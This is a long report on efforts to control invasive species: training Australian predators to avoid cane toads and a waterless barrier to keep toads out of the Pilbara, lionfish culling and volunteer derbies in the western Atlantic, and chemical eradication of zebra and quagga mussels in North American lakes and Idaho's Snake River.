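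This large difference depended on which lizards took part. The rangers found shy monitors that the scientists had missed, and these learned better than the bold ones. Georgia Ward-Fear, who led the work, told the University of Sydney (2019) that the significant result was due to the shy animals. Training may therefore do less for a whole population, which includes many bold lizards. Conservation Evidence's *Use conditioned taste aversion*, a summary of published trials, also lists a controlled study in which training improved the survival of yellow-spotted monitors at only one of two sites.

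A later trial, described in *Teacher toads* (Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues, 2024), tested whole populations. Researchers picked seven sites that toads were about to invade and released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of them over two wet seasons. Cameras recorded the monitors at each site before and after the adult toads came. Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, reports that monitor numbers fell by as much as 94% at the four untreated sites. The treated populations ended the study at between 35% and 140% of their earlier size. Even the worst-affected treated population, which lost nearly two thirds of its lizards, fared much better than the worst-affected untreated one.

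Crocodiles needed a different method. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues hung 2,395 baits just above the water in four gorge systems. Each bait was a toad carcass with its head, organs and main poison glands removed and its legs injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the first and last of five nights, they hung chicken necks beside the toads to check whether the crocodiles had merely lost their appetite.

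The crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At one isolated pool they ate 76% of the chicken on the last night but only 26% of the toad, so they had learned to tell the two apart. Lithium chloride is salty, however, and the team never offered an untreated toad, so the crocodiles may have been avoiding salty meat rather than toads. The count of dead crocodiles is better evidence than bait uptake. The fullest record comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where toads arrived in 2019 and the team baited late in 2021, and from Roundwater, a series of unbaited pools 5 km downstream.

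| Year | Deaths at Danggu (share of population) | Deaths at Roundwater (share of population) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues describe an immediate 95% fall in deaths at Danggu. This overstates the baits' effect, because it compares a few weeks at the end of 2021 with entire earlier seasons. Nine crocodiles had died that year before the baiting finished, far fewer than the sixty or so in each of the previous two years, so deaths had apparently begun to fall for some other reason. Perhaps toads had already killed many of the crocodiles most likely to eat them. The figure for 2022 covers a full season and is about a third of the earlier rate. Deaths at Roundwater stayed high over the same period, which suggests that baiting helped, but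 Roundwater was the only control site and had just 22 crocodiles when baiting began.

Results from two gorge sites at Bandilngan add some support. Toads first reached the sites in 2021, and a wave of crocodile deaths would normally have followed. The team recorded four deaths before and during the baiting and none afterwards in 2021 or 2022. However, Bandilngan had no unbaited pools for comparison, and the team baited again in 2022. In that second round, the crocodiles took many baits at first but lost interest faster than they had the year before, presumably because some had forgotten what they learned in 2021 and had to relearn it.

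### What people still try

Volunteers still catch toads by hand. In 2011 the government concluded that this satisfied local communities but did not slow the spread or reduce toad numbers beyond small areas. DBCA now uses these "musters" more narrowly, to clear isolated groups more than 50 km ahead of the front and to reduce toad numbers at important wetlands and gorges. The captured toads also provide meat for the quoll sausages.

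Such work can succeed against a stray toad. The Queenslander's *Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state* (2026) reported that searchers found a single stowaway in Adelaide, far outside the toads' range, in November 2026. Tadpole traps are another local tool. They are baited with toad toxins, which attract the tadpoles because they eat cane toad eggs, and can catch large numbers of tadpoles before they leave the water. Like hand collection, trapping has to be repeated, because one missed clutch can restock a pond.

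The largest current project is a waterless barrier to keep toads out of the Pilbara, a mining and cattle region south-west of the Kimberley. To get there, toads must pass through a dry corridor between the Great Sandy Desert and the Indian Ocean. They can cross it in the wet season but need permanent water to survive the dry season, and almost all of that water comes from cattle stations. Engineers would replace open dams with tanks and raised troughs, and repair leaks, at about 150 places along a 150 km stretch. A single leaking pipe can keep 1,000 toads alive, according to Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA*.

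6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026) reported in November that the project had received its final funding and approval. The toads were then 107 km east of Broome, near the corridor's northern end, and would take about two years to reach the town at their usual speed. Researchers expect that without a barrier the toads will reach the Pilbara by 2041 and threaten 25 native species there. Judy Dunlop, an ecologist at Curtin University, said in Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) that removing established toads from the region would be "virtually impossible", but that the cost of containment was modest.

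The barrier has strong support from modelling but has not yet been tested against toads. *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025), by BHP, a mining company that is helping to fund the research, gives it a better than 99% chance of halting the invasion. Australian Mining Review's *BHP partners with Curtin to tackle toad invasion* forecasts only that it will probably stall the toads for more than 50 years. Either result would depend on station owners keeping the water points toad-proof and on somebody catching toads carried across by truck. If the barrier works, it will show that officials were too pessimistic in 2010, when they expected toads to fill their whole potential range however much was spent.

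Gene editing has revived hopes of controlling the toads more widely. Rick Shine, who has studied cane toads for decades, and the molecular biologist Maciej Maselko want to delete a piece of the toad's DNA so that its tadpoles never become adults. These "eternal tadpoles" would stay in a pond and eat wild toads' eggs. They could never breed, so they would not spread on their own as the CSIRO virus was meant to. That should make them safer, but people would have to stock each pond separately. Gurn described the idea in August 2025 as a potential solution that still needed testing. Using it outdoors would require approval from Australia's gene technology regulator.

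### Whether this is suppression

Nobody is suppressing cane toads across most of their range. The lamprey agencies set a target number of lampreys for each lake and poison streams to reach it. Australia has no comparable target for toads, and its musters hold numbers down only at scattered sites. The Pilbara barrier is meant to contain toads rather than suppress them. Taste aversion protects the toads' victims and leaves the toads alone, an approach Robertson and colleagues call impact adaptation. In the monitor trial, conservationists even added toads to the landscape.

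The attempt to limit deaths among predators is the part of the programme that comes closest to suppression, but so far it too covers only selected places. Rangers from Dambimangari country, on the Kimberley coast, said in late 2025 that scale was now the main challenge in training quolls to avoid cane toads, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science teaching quolls to avoid cane toads*. Tides, weather and the need for helicopters restrict where they can work.

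Protecting predators could have an advantage over suppressing toads because people might eventually be able to stop. Once toads breed at a site, each new generation of predators can learn to avoid them by encountering young ones. Molloy quotes Ward-Fear as optimistic that a single release of young toads could have long-term effects. Predators have fared differently in places that toads invaded long ago. Lace monitors, a tree-climbing relative of the yellow-spotted species, are common at some sites where toads have lived for decades, according to *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*. Yellow-spotted monitors persist alongside toads but remain rare, and at some sites toads were still killing crocodiles more than ten years after arriving. Most of these populations had no training before the toads came, and the trained ones have not yet lived with toads long enough to show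 whether they will do better.

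## Lionfish in the western Atlantic

Lionfish are striped, venomous reef fish from the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Aquarium owners probably released the first ones in the western Atlantic, where two closely related species now live from the north-eastern United States to Brazil. Nobody is trying to remove them from the whole region. Divers spear them on particular reefs, hoping to keep their numbers too low to deplete the native fish there. Culling often reduces lionfish numbers, but the evidence that native fish recover as a result is much weaker.

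### Why the region is out of reach

The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *2018 Lionfish Summit* (2018), a report on a meeting of managers and researchers, dates the first lionfish sighting to 1985, off south-east Florida. Lionfish stayed scarce until the early 2000s and then multiplied rapidly. They reached the Bahamas in 2004 and the Florida Keys in 2009. Some invaded reefs have held about 400 lionfish per hectare, compared with about 26 in the native range. Lionfish have since spread far south to Brazil, where they had appeared along about 60% of the coast within five years, according to *Cryptobenthic reef fishes may not be safe from invasive lionfish*.

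Lionfish can breed at about a year old. A female releases roughly 25,000 eggs every four days year-round, or more than two million annually. Few native predators eat lionfish of any age. The larvae drift in the open sea for about a month, so the young fish that settle on a reef have often hatched elsewhere, perhaps in another country. Killing the adults on one reef does little to reduce the number of larvae that arrive there later.

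Depth also protects many adults. Lionfish live on reefs as deep as 150 metres, but Andradi-Brown, Grey and colleagues note in *Depth-dependent effects of culling* that most culling stops at about 30 metres, near the limit for recreational divers. In many species of reef fish, the largest and most fertile individuals live deepest. Blue Ventures' *Managing Invasive Lionfish in Belizes Marine Protected Areas* (2020) states that total eradication "is no longer considered possible".

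### How many lionfish people would have to remove

Morris, Shertzer and Rice (2011), in *A stage-based matrix population model of invasive lionfish with implications for control*, modeled larvae, juveniles and adults month by month. With their estimates of survival and egg production, the population grew by 12% a month, nearly quadrupling in a year. By the break-even rule, removing 11% of every life stage each month would stop that growth. But nobody can catch drifting larvae, so divers would have to remove about 27% of adults every month, or about 15% of both adults and juveniles. These figures are rough because the growth rate depended most on how many larvae die, which the researchers had to estimate from data on other fish.

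They also assumed that crowding does not affect breeding, which suits a new invasion better than an old one. Barbour, Allen and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating the Potential Efficacy of Invasive Lionfish (Pterois volitans) Removals*, modelled an established population, in which each remaining adult contributes more young as numbers fall. They aimed to reduce the population's egg production to about a third of its natural level, a more modest target than eradication. Divers would need to remove 35% of the catchable lionfish every year if they could catch one-year-old fish, or 65% if they mostly caught fish aged two and older. When the simulated culling ended after 50 years, the lionfish returned to 90% of their natural biomass in only six years. The recovery took up to 16 years when the model assumed that lionfish live longer or compensate less for losses.

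Neither model includes larvae from elsewhere. Johnston and Purkis (2015), in *A Coordinated and Sustained International Strategy is Required to Turn the Tide*, added ocean currents and used the Carolinas as their test case. In their model, managers there could suppress lionfish by removing 20% of the biomass every month, but only if every place that sends larvae to the Carolinas did the same. If the sources of the last 5% of larvae were ignored, the required cull rose above 60% and reduced the population for only five years. NSU Newsroom, their university's news site, adds that the cull would have to include small fish and fish in deep or remote water. This is one model of one area, but it suggests that a regional campaign could fail because it leaves out a few places that supply only a small share of the larvae.

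### Finding a tolerable density

Functional eradication starts from how much damage lionfish do on a single reef. Green, Dulvy and colleagues set out the method in *Linking removal targets to the ecological effects of invaders* (2014). Lionfish deplete a reef when they eat fish faster than the remaining fish can replace the lost weight. Researchers count and measure every fish small enough for a lionfish to swallow, measure the lionfish, and record the water temperature, which affects how fast fish grow and how much they eat. From this they estimate how much new fish the reef produces and how many lionfish would eat exactly that amount. Because the inputs are uncertain, they repeat the calculation many times and get a range of lionfish densities.

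The same researchers tested their predictions in the Bahamas. For 18 months they kept lionfish below the estimated limit on some reefs, while numbers on others stayed above it. According to a summary by the Reef Environmental Education Foundation in Florida, the biomass of native prey rose by an average of 50 to 70% where lionfish were below the limit and fell by a further 50% where they were above it. Lionfish had to be reduced by 25 to 92% to reach the limit, depending on the reef. This is the best evidence for functional eradication, because the researchers had predicted the limits and the prey recovered without divers having to find every lionfish.

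The limit varies so much from place to place that a single regional target could be badly wrong. Researchers estimated it at 20 to 32 lionfish per hectare for Buck Island in the US Virgin Islands, and other estimates range from 10 to 93. Some reefs may not need culling. In *No change in key reef fish herbivores or reef fisher yields*, Vallès, Walcott and Oxenford (2025) found no change in Barbados's main plant-eating reef fish or in its fishers' catches a decade after lionfish arrived.

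### Volunteer derbies

Volunteers do much of the culling. In *Mobilizing volunteers to sustain local suppression of a global marine invasion*, Green, Underwood and Akins studied "derbies", one-day contests with cash prizes for the teams that catch the most, the largest and the smallest lionfish. From 2012 to 2014 they surveyed 60 sites around Green Turtle Cay in the Bahamas and 60 around Key Largo in Florida before and after each year's derby. Some of these sites were in places no team fished and served as a comparison.

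| | Green Turtle Cay | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Lionfish per hectare at the start | 32 | 131 |
| Average weight of a lionfish at the start | 128 g | 61 g |
| Small native fish per hectare at the start | 100 kg | 354 kg |
| Estimated limit, lionfish per hectare | 10 | 93 |
| Average reduction after a derby | 53% | 52% |
| New lionfish per hectare each year | 10 | 62 |
| Density at the end compared with the start | 67% lower | 51% lower |

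In the Bahamas, lionfish biomass stayed at or below the estimated limit between derbies. In Florida, it returned almost to its old level every year, partly because the average lionfish was getting heavier. Lionfish also got heavier at sites nobody had fished, so culling was probably not the cause. Heavier fish eat more, so a limit set as a number of fish becomes too high.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the rate of new arrivals. If a yearly derby removes 52% of Key Largo's lionfish and 62 per hectare arrive before the next, the earlier formula for a population fed by newcomers gives about 57 per hectare just after a derby and 119 just before the next, so the population would be above the limit of 93 for part of every year. Two derbies a year would keep it between about 29 and 60, which supports a suggestion by Green and colleagues to hold them twice as often. The same calculation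 for Green Turtle Cay gives 9 after a derby and 19 before the next, so the margin was thin even there, although the lionfish were getting smaller.

The study's best-known result is that derbies reduced lionfish density by an average of 52% over 192 square kilometres. Teams reported searching that whole area, but they cannot have halved lionfish density throughout it. No derby had more than 83 participants or caught more than 31.7 fish per person. Even a derby with both that turnout and that catch rate would have removed only about 2,600 lionfish, fewer than one for every five hectares of the smallest area searched. The teams must have halved the density on only a small part of the seabed, presumably the reefs and ledges where lionfish gather. That may be enough to protect the fish there, but it is much less than halving lionfish density across 192 square kilometres.

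Catches are also a poor guide to success. Green and colleagues found no relationship between the number of fish caught and the share of the population removed. Keys Weekly's *Derby Removes Record Number of Invasive Lionfish From Florida Keys Waters* (2026) reports a record catch at Key Largo in April 2026, with one team catching 659 lionfish. Five teams caught more than 300 each, and REEF (2026) credits larger combined crews and better strategies. The record could mean that divers have become better at finding lionfish, that there are more to find, or both. Catches this large do show that more than a decade of derbies has not made lionfish rare around Key Largo.

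### Diminishing returns

Removing half of a reef's lionfish is fairly quick, but removing most of the rest takes longer. In *Effectiveness of removals of the invasive lionfish*, Usseglio, Selwyn and colleagues (2017) sent divers repeatedly to seven small plots on Turneffe Atoll in Belize. They estimated that removing 50% of the lionfish took about 0.7 diver-hours per 1,000 square metres, and removing 90% took about 2.4. On at least three of the plots, the divers never completed two dives in a row without finding a lionfish.

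Those plots held 110 to 290 lionfish per hectare. In *Multiple drivers of invasive lionfish culling efficiency in marine protected areas*, Davis, Akins and colleagues studied much sparser populations on 33 protected reefs in the Gulf of Mexico, Florida and the Virgin Islands from 2013 to 2019. One diver in each pair tried to spear every lionfish they saw while the other recorded the result. Over 867 attempts, divers removed an average of 75% of the lionfish they saw on a visit, but the share dropped below half on reefs with fewer than 20 per hectare. The researchers estimated that a pair of novices would need 28 minutes to deal with a dozen lionfish at midday, while experts would need nine minutes near dawn or dusk.

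Davis and colleagues recommend giving low priority to reefs that stay below 20 lionfish per hectare. Divers catch less there, and a review of earlier studies suggests that keeping density below 25 makes serious damage to native fish unlikely. The rule is sensible in general, but it doesn't suit every reef. At Green Turtle Cay, where prey was sparse, the estimated limit was 10, so managers following the rule would stop culling while lionfish might still be depleting the reef's fish. Repeated culling also did not reliably reduce density on the 33 reefs studied. Density fell in the Florida Keys and the Flower Garden Banks, off Texas, did not change significantly at Buck Island, and rose in Florida's Biscayne National Park.

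The most discouraging experiment so far also took place at Biscayne. In *Evidence of a limit to benefits from culling lionfish*, Hyman, Albins and colleagues (2026) compared sites culled monthly, every four months or not at all over two years. Monthly culling moderately reduced the number of lionfish, while culling every four months made no appreciable difference. Neither schedule substantially changed the total weight of lionfish or the abundance of native prey. The effect on numbers depended on how many lionfish a site had at the start. Drawing on earlier work as well, Hyman and colleagues conclude that culling achieves less once lionfish are already scarce.

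These results are consistent with functional eradication. If lionfish are already below a reef's limit, they are not depleting its prey, so killing more of them should not help. The experiment is still a serious problem for culling programmes, because most cannot afford monthly visits, and in Biscayne these brought no clear benefit to native fish. If lionfish are scarce for some other reason, managers could also spend years crediting culling for low numbers it did not cause. They can only find out whether culling is responsible by surveying both lionfish and prey and leaving some reefs unculled for comparison.

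Movement between reefs can make infrequent culling less effective, even where lionfish are common. In *Density-dependent colonization and natural disturbance limit the effectiveness of invasive lionfish culling*, Smith, Green and colleagues (2017) culled lionfish on natural reefs every three or six months in a 21-month experiment. At first, both schedules reduced lionfish density by 60 to 79% on average, though with large uncertainty. They had similar effects because lionfish from other reefs quickly moved in. The number of native prey species rose slightly, but prey biomass kept falling. After a hurricane, the culled reefs had more lionfish than the unculled ones, and prey biomass fell by 92% on reefs culled every six months. The storm itself may have killed or displaced many of the prey fish, so lionfish may not have caused the whole loss.

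More frequent culling seems to work better in some places. On the Honduran island of Roatán, dive operators culled lionfish at some sites two or three times a month, and *Ongoing removals of invasive lionfish in Honduras* reports 20 times less lionfish biomass there than at similar sites without culling. The researchers compared existing dive sites and did not measure how many larvae reached each one, so some of the difference may have other causes. In Colombia's Tayrona park, *Spatial and temporal distribution of the invasive lionfish Pterois volitans* found fewer lionfish in one culled bay than in two unculled ones, but no clear benefit in a second culled bay.

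The results of culling depend on more than its frequency. A single derby halved lionfish density at Key Largo's fished sites, while culling every four months barely changed it in Biscayne. Starting density is the most likely explanation, but the two places also differ in habitat, divers and currents.

### Deep reefs

Bermuda has many more lionfish on its deep reefs than on its shallow ones. Goodbody-Gringley, Chequer and colleagues (2023) culled them at three deep sites every month from July to December 2017, and again in May 2018 and January 2019. Oceanbites, a website that summarises marine research, reports that lionfish density fell significantly over the first six months, rose slightly during the break, and then stayed much lower after the cull in May. The share of females fell too, which might reduce breeding.

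Native fish declined along with the lionfish, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect seasonal changes in the ocean were responsible, and the same changes could have caused some of the decline in lionfish. The trial showed that trained people can work at these depths, but not that they could do so across the region, since diving that deep takes technical skills and equipment that few volunteers have.

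Traps might reach more of the lionfish in deep water. At Florida's 2018 summit, Stephen Gittings, a scientist at the US ocean agency NOAA, described a trap with an internal structure that attracts lionfish and a hinge that stops a lost trap from catching fish. Officials still worried that traps could catch or entangle other species, and most of the deep habitat is in federal waters, where testers need special permits. Florida's policy did not depend on traps succeeding. Its stated aim was a lionfish population "controlled so there are minimal negative impacts", and it did not mention eradication.

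### Bounties and fishing

Derbies happen a few days a year, so managers have looked for ways to keep people killing lionfish the rest of the time, such as paying for each fish. *Lessons From the Western Atlantic Lionfish Invasion to Inform Management* (Ulman, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reviews the Atlantic experience for Mediterranean countries, which have their own lionfish invasion. A French leaflet drawn from the review, *Bonnes et mauvaises pratiques pour la gestion du poisson-lion*, advises against relying on bounties because the money can run out quickly. New larvae keep arriving, so the payments would have to continue indefinitely. The leaflet also discourages divers from feeding speared lionfish to native predators in the hope of teaching them to hunt lionfish. The predators learn to expect food and become aggressive towards divers.

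Florida has tried cheaper incentives. It dropped the licence requirement for people who catch lionfish with approved gear, removed the catch limit, and gave successful hunters prizes, including a coin that let them take an extra lobster in the two-day sport season.

The leaflet recommends fishing as a more durable option. If people will buy lionfish to eat, the cull can pay for itself. But fishers prefer large fish because they have more meat, and in the model by Barbour and colleagues, catching mainly larger fish raised the required removal from 35% to 65% a year. Lionfish rarely take a baited hook, so most fishers have to spear them in shallow water. As numbers fall, each fish takes longer to catch, and a fisher may stop making money well before lionfish numbers fall to the reef's limit.

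In the United States, federal fishery managers must prevent overfishing and maximise the long-term catch, but they would want lionfish to be overfished. *Optimum lionfish yield* (Bogdanoff, Shertzer and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a separate concept for managing lionfish fisheries, with a set of indicators to guide it. Any such fishery needs enough lionfish to keep fishers in business, so its success would give some people a reason to oppose any future method of eradication.

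### Decline without culling

In August 2017 a disease that causes skin ulcers appeared among lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico, and their numbers then fell sharply. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* (Harris, Fogg and colleagues, 2020) suggests that crowding and low genetic diversity could make lionfish vulnerable to disease. Davis and colleagues cite a drop of up to 80% in the number of young fish joining the population. At the 2018 summit, the fisheries scientist William Patterson said that disease, competition and cannibalism might already be providing some natural control.

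A disease can spread to places divers cannot reach, but nobody controls it or can count on it to last. If Barbour and colleagues are right about how fast lionfish populations recover, even a severe outbreak might reduce them for only several years. Researchers have also reported declines in the Bahamas. Such declines make it harder to judge a culling programme only by comparing lionfish numbers before and after it began.

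### Local success and regional failure

Lionfish eat the fish around them, so a reef with few lionfish can keep its native fish even if the next reef has lost most of its own. The Bahamian experiment shows that this can happen, although later trials have mostly failed to reproduce the recovery of prey. But local managers cannot control how many new lionfish arrive. Key Largo had six times as many newcomers per hectare as Green Turtle Cay, and an annual derby that was adequate at Green Turtle Cay fell short at Key Largo.

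The area protected by culling will also remain small, because divers return to shallow, accessible reefs but not to deep or remote ones. *Cryptobenthic reef fishes may not be safe from invasive lionfish* cites a finding that 88% of marine protected areas in the south-western Atlantic have no regular culling.

Because lionfish larvae drift between countries, each government has less incentive to cull more. A country that kills its adult lionfish helps its own reefs immediately, but much of the reduction in larvae benefits countries downstream. Governments therefore have good reason to protect their best dive sites, but much less reason to pay for culling on remote reefs whose larvae mainly drift to their neighbours.

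## Zebra and quagga mussels in North America

Zebra and quagga mussels are thumbnail-sized freshwater shellfish from eastern Europe. Ships brought them to the Great Lakes in the 1980s, and they now live in hundreds of North American lakes and rivers. In most of these waters, nobody tries to reduce their numbers. Power stations and waterworks protect their own pipes, and governments inspect boats to slow the spread. People have cleared the mussels from a few very small lakes, and since 2023 Idaho has been trying to clear them from a large river.

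### Arrival and spread

Both species probably crossed the Atlantic in ballast water, which ships take on for stability and pump out in port. Biologists first recorded zebra mussels in June 1988, in Lake St. Clair, between Lakes Huron and Erie. In 1989 mussels clogged the water system of Detroit Edison's power station in Monroe, Michigan, and forced the plant to shut down, according to Park and Hushak's study of control costs for the Ohio Sea Grant programme. The town also lost its water supply for three days that year.

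Currents carry the mussels downstream, and boats carry them overland between lakes. They reached Minnesota's Duluth Harbor in 1989, and East Metro Water's *Zebra mussels found in Big Carnelian Lake* (2024) counts 359 infested inland lakes in the state, with 14 new infestations in 2024. In the West, officials found quagga mussels in Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River, in early 2007. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *The Economic Impact of Invasive Mussels* names a pleasure boat as the probable source.

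### Why removal is so difficult

A female zebra mussel can release half a million eggs. The larvae, called veligers, drift for two to four weeks (McCartney, 2017, *The status of MAISRC research on zebra mussel prevention and control*). Each then attaches itself with tough threads to any firm surface, including another mussel. Unlike lamprey larvae, which stay in streambeds, the microscopic mussel larvae can be anywhere in a lake. The adults may be under a dock, inside a pipe or in a crack in the rock.

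Quagga mussels are even harder to reach. Zebra mussels mostly live on hard surfaces in fairly shallow water, but quaggas also settle on soft mud and breed in cold water. They live more than 100 metres down in Lake Michigan, where they have largely replaced zebra mussels.

### How plants keep their water flowing

Managers of a plant that draws water from an infested lake can only stop larvae from settling in the pipes and remove the ones that do, because they can't do anything about the mussels in the lake.

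Managers start by finding out when larvae are present. Staff pass water through a fine net, check the catch under a microscope, and hang plates near the intake to see when young mussels begin to settle. In cool climates the larvae appear only in the warmer months, so managers can save money by treating the water only then.

Most treatment uses chlorine or another oxidising chemical, such as potassium permanganate, injected at the mouth of the intake to protect the whole pipe. A low, continuous dose keeps larvae from settling. Operators can instead let some mussels settle and kill them periodically, but each treatment has to be long because adults that sense the chemical can keep their shells shut for days or even weeks. Waterworks often dose continuously because they already need the chemicals for other purposes. Managers of power stations found, after years of trial and error, that periodic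 treatment was enough. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form harmful by-products, and plants may have to neutralise the chlorine before they release the water. United Water (2020), a Californian water district, ran its own trials of chlorine, permanganate and a copper product, and tested adult mussels in water from different sources.

Filters with openings smaller than a larva avoid these problems but suit only modest flows. At a hydroelectric dam, they can protect the cooling and fire-fighting systems, whereas the flow through the turbines is far too large to filter. Ultraviolet lamps injure passing larvae so that they don't settle, but muddy water blocks the light and adults already in the pipe survive. Silicone coatings make it hard for mussels to grip grates and intake walls, though workers have to renew the coatings as they wear.

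Some mussels get through anyway, so plants also schedule cleaning. If a plant has two intakes, staff can close one and scrape it while the other supplies the water. They also have to remove the shells, because dead mussels that break loose can block narrower pipes further in.

### What this costs

In late 2004, researchers sent a questionnaire to nearly 1,600 power and drinking-water companies across the zebra mussel's range. They received answers for 447 plants, of which more than a third had found mussels. Plants with any mussel-related costs had spent or lost an average of about $500,000 each since 1989. Waterworks producing more than 10 million gallons a day averaged $500,000, and smaller ones averaged $100,000 to $150,000. Yearly costs had fallen from about $44,000 per plant in the early years to about $30,000, even before adjusting for inflation, probably because managers had learned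 what worked.

Scaling the survey results up to both sectors gives a total of $267 million for 1989 to 2004, with an uncertainty range of $161 million to $467 million. Fewer than half of the eligible companies replied, and power companies were especially reluctant to respond. The total excludes other industries, fisheries and recreation.

Much larger figures circulate, but most are less well supported. Scientific American noted that costs had never approached the $4 billion that government officials predicted in the early 1990s, and that documented control costs stood at $120 million. The $120 million figure came from Hushak's survey of Great Lakes facilities and covered 1989 to 1994. The US Fish and Wildlife Service once estimated that the mussels could cost water users around the Great Lakes $5 billion over ten years. The Washington Examiner's *Prince William works to eradicate zebra mussels*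 reported damage there "as high as $5 billion annually". A US Army Corps of Engineers page, *Economic Impacts of Zebra Mussel Infestation*, repeats an estimate of $3.1 billion for the power industry alone between 1993 and 1999.

A more careful total, given in testimony by O'Neill (2008), a New York Sea Grant specialist, still looks too high. He put the cost for 1989 to 2007 at between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, and attributed about half to power generation and almost a third to drinking water. That implies at least $800 million for the two sectors in the 2004 survey, three times what the survey found. The three additional years account for only about $42 million of the difference, at $30,000 a year for each of the roughly 470 affected plants. O'Neill extrapolated from surveys to allow for the mussels' wider range, and most of the difference probably comes from his assumptions.

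### Clearing small lakes

The first successful eradication in open water was at Millbrook Quarry, a flooded 12-acre quarry in Virginia that is 93 feet deep. Officials discovered zebra mussels there in August 2002 and then needed more than three years to study the options and raise the money. *Virginia to eradicate zebra mussels* (2006) describes the plan to pump in nearly 300,000 pounds of potassium chloride for $365,069. The treatment took about three weeks and was meant to reach about 100 parts per million of potassium, a concentration that the Bureau of Reclamation (2017) cites as lethal to mussels. In May 2006 the state confirmed that the mussels were gone, and nobody has reported their return.

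SOLitude Lake Management's *First Recorded Instance of Lake-wide Eradication Of Quagga Mussels*, a page by a lake treatment company, gives the cost of treatment as $0.54 per cubic metre, which implies a volume of about 676,000 cubic metres. At the same price, treating Lake Michigan would cost more than $2.5 trillion. It would also do enormous damage, because potassium can kill native mussels, crayfish and zooplankton, although it spares most fish.

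Eradication failed in Minnesota's Christmas Lake even though people found the mussels early and acted fast. An early-detection programme discovered them in August 2014, apparently only around a public boat ramp. Lund, Bloodsworth Cattoor and colleagues (2017), in *Zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha) eradication efforts in Christmas Lake, Minnesota*, describe seven treatments with three products: potash (unrefined potassium chloride), a copper compound and a pesticide made from dead bacteria. During the copper treatment, the concentration fell from 1 to 0.5 milligrams per litre within eight hours, so crews put up a floating barrier to hold the chemical in place.

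The poisons worked where crews applied them, and divers found no survivors among about 5,500 mussels in the first treatment area. But in October 2015 searchers found 16 mussels on structures taken from untreated sites across the lake. Most were juveniles, so the population was already breeding. The state then gave up, as MPR News' *DNR loses fight against zebra mussels in Christmas Lake* (2015) reported. The largest treatment covered 41,000 square metres, or 4% of the lake, and the effort cost about $70,000. The Star Tribune reported that treating the entire lake would have cost too much and harmed other species.

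This result was typical. Dahlberg, Waller and colleagues (2023), in *Open water dreissenid mussel control projects*, reviewed 33 projects in 23 lakes. Sixteen were rapid responses to new infestations, each treating only part of a lake. The treatments nearly always cleared the treated area at first, but mussels turned up again in all 15 cases with long-term data. Two of those cases may be more successful than they appear, because nobody has reported an adult mussel in either lake since the early detections.

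Attempts to clear established populations did better, with four successes in eight projects, because crews treated the whole surface or the whole shoreline. Lake size also seems to have mattered. The four cleared lakes were all about 12 hectares or smaller, based on the areas Dahlberg and colleagues list. The four failures were repeated attempts on two lakes of more than 40 hectares, Base Lake in Nebraska and Highland Lake in Illinois. Crews treated the entire surface of Base Lake with copper sulphate in 2008 and 2009. The mussels disappeared from surveys both times but later came back. Eight projects are too few to establish a size limit, and one success dates from 2021, which left little time for survivors to appear before the review.

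Draining a lake can also fail. Colorado drained Highline Lake and refilled it in 2025, but by October workers had found more adult zebra mussels there than ever, according to KOOL 107.9's *Colorado Has a Zebra Mussel Problem at This Popular Lake*.

Managers have rarely tried suppression in open water. In 2019 researchers treated a whole bay of Minnesota's Lake Minnetonka with copper. The state's Department of Natural Resources reports that there were fewer adults and larvae a year later, followed by a slow rebound. Mussels from the rest of the lake can always recolonize a treated bay.

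### Copper in the Snake River

Idaho is attempting a much harder eradication in the Snake River. Officials found quagga larvae near Twin Falls in September 2023, and within weeks the state was treating the river with Natrix, a copper-based poison. Crews fed it into the intake of a hydroelectric plant, where the turbines mixed it with the river water. They were expected to use about 40,000 gallons (Boise State Public Radio, 2023).

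Baldwin, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Fate and effects to the benthic community of a copper treatment*, give the amount as 19,300 kg. That is presumably the weight of the copper alone, since 40,000 gallons of liquid would weigh about 150,000 kg. At the target of one part per million, that much copper would treat about 19 million cubic metres of water, nearly 30 times the volume of Millbrook Quarry.

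The state has treated the river every year since. The table draws on the Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2026 Snake River Treatment Plan* and other state figures.

| Treatment | Stretch treated | Method | What crews found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About 10 km | Natrix at 1 part per million of copper for ten days | Mussels again in 2024, in lower numbers |
| October 2024 and February 2025 | From near Hansen Bridge to Centennial Waterfront Park | Natrix at the same dose, then potash in still pools | Mussels concentrated in 5.6 km of river |
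| September to October 2025 | The remaining 5.6 km | Natrix at the same dose for 200 hours | Eight larvae and seven adults by mid-August 2026 |
| August to September 2026 | From just above Twin Falls Dam to Shoshone Falls | Natrix and a second copper product, with extra treatment of pools and cracks | Officials were urging further treatment in October |

The trend is encouraging. Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *Sampling Shows Another Decline in Snake River Quagga Mussel Population* (2026) reports 77% fewer larvae than in 2025, based on more than 420 samples from the infested stretch. But that is a fall from about 35 larvae to eight, so chance differences in a few samples could change the percentage a lot. Divers have also found that adults survived earlier treatments in crevices. Like the springs and backwaters that shelter lamprey larvae, these crevices protect some animals from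 treatment, which breaks the rule that every animal must be at risk.

Crews eradicated quagga mussels from Billmeyer Quarry in Pennsylvania, one of the four small lakes they cleared, but there is no precedent in a large river. OPB's *How Idaho hopes to eradicate its quagga mussel invasion* (2026) overlooks the quarry when it states that nobody has ever eradicated quagga mussels once they were detected. Dawson's *Idaho ag leader shares latest quagga treatment details with lawmakers* (October 2026) reported that officials still wanted to continue pursuing eradication.

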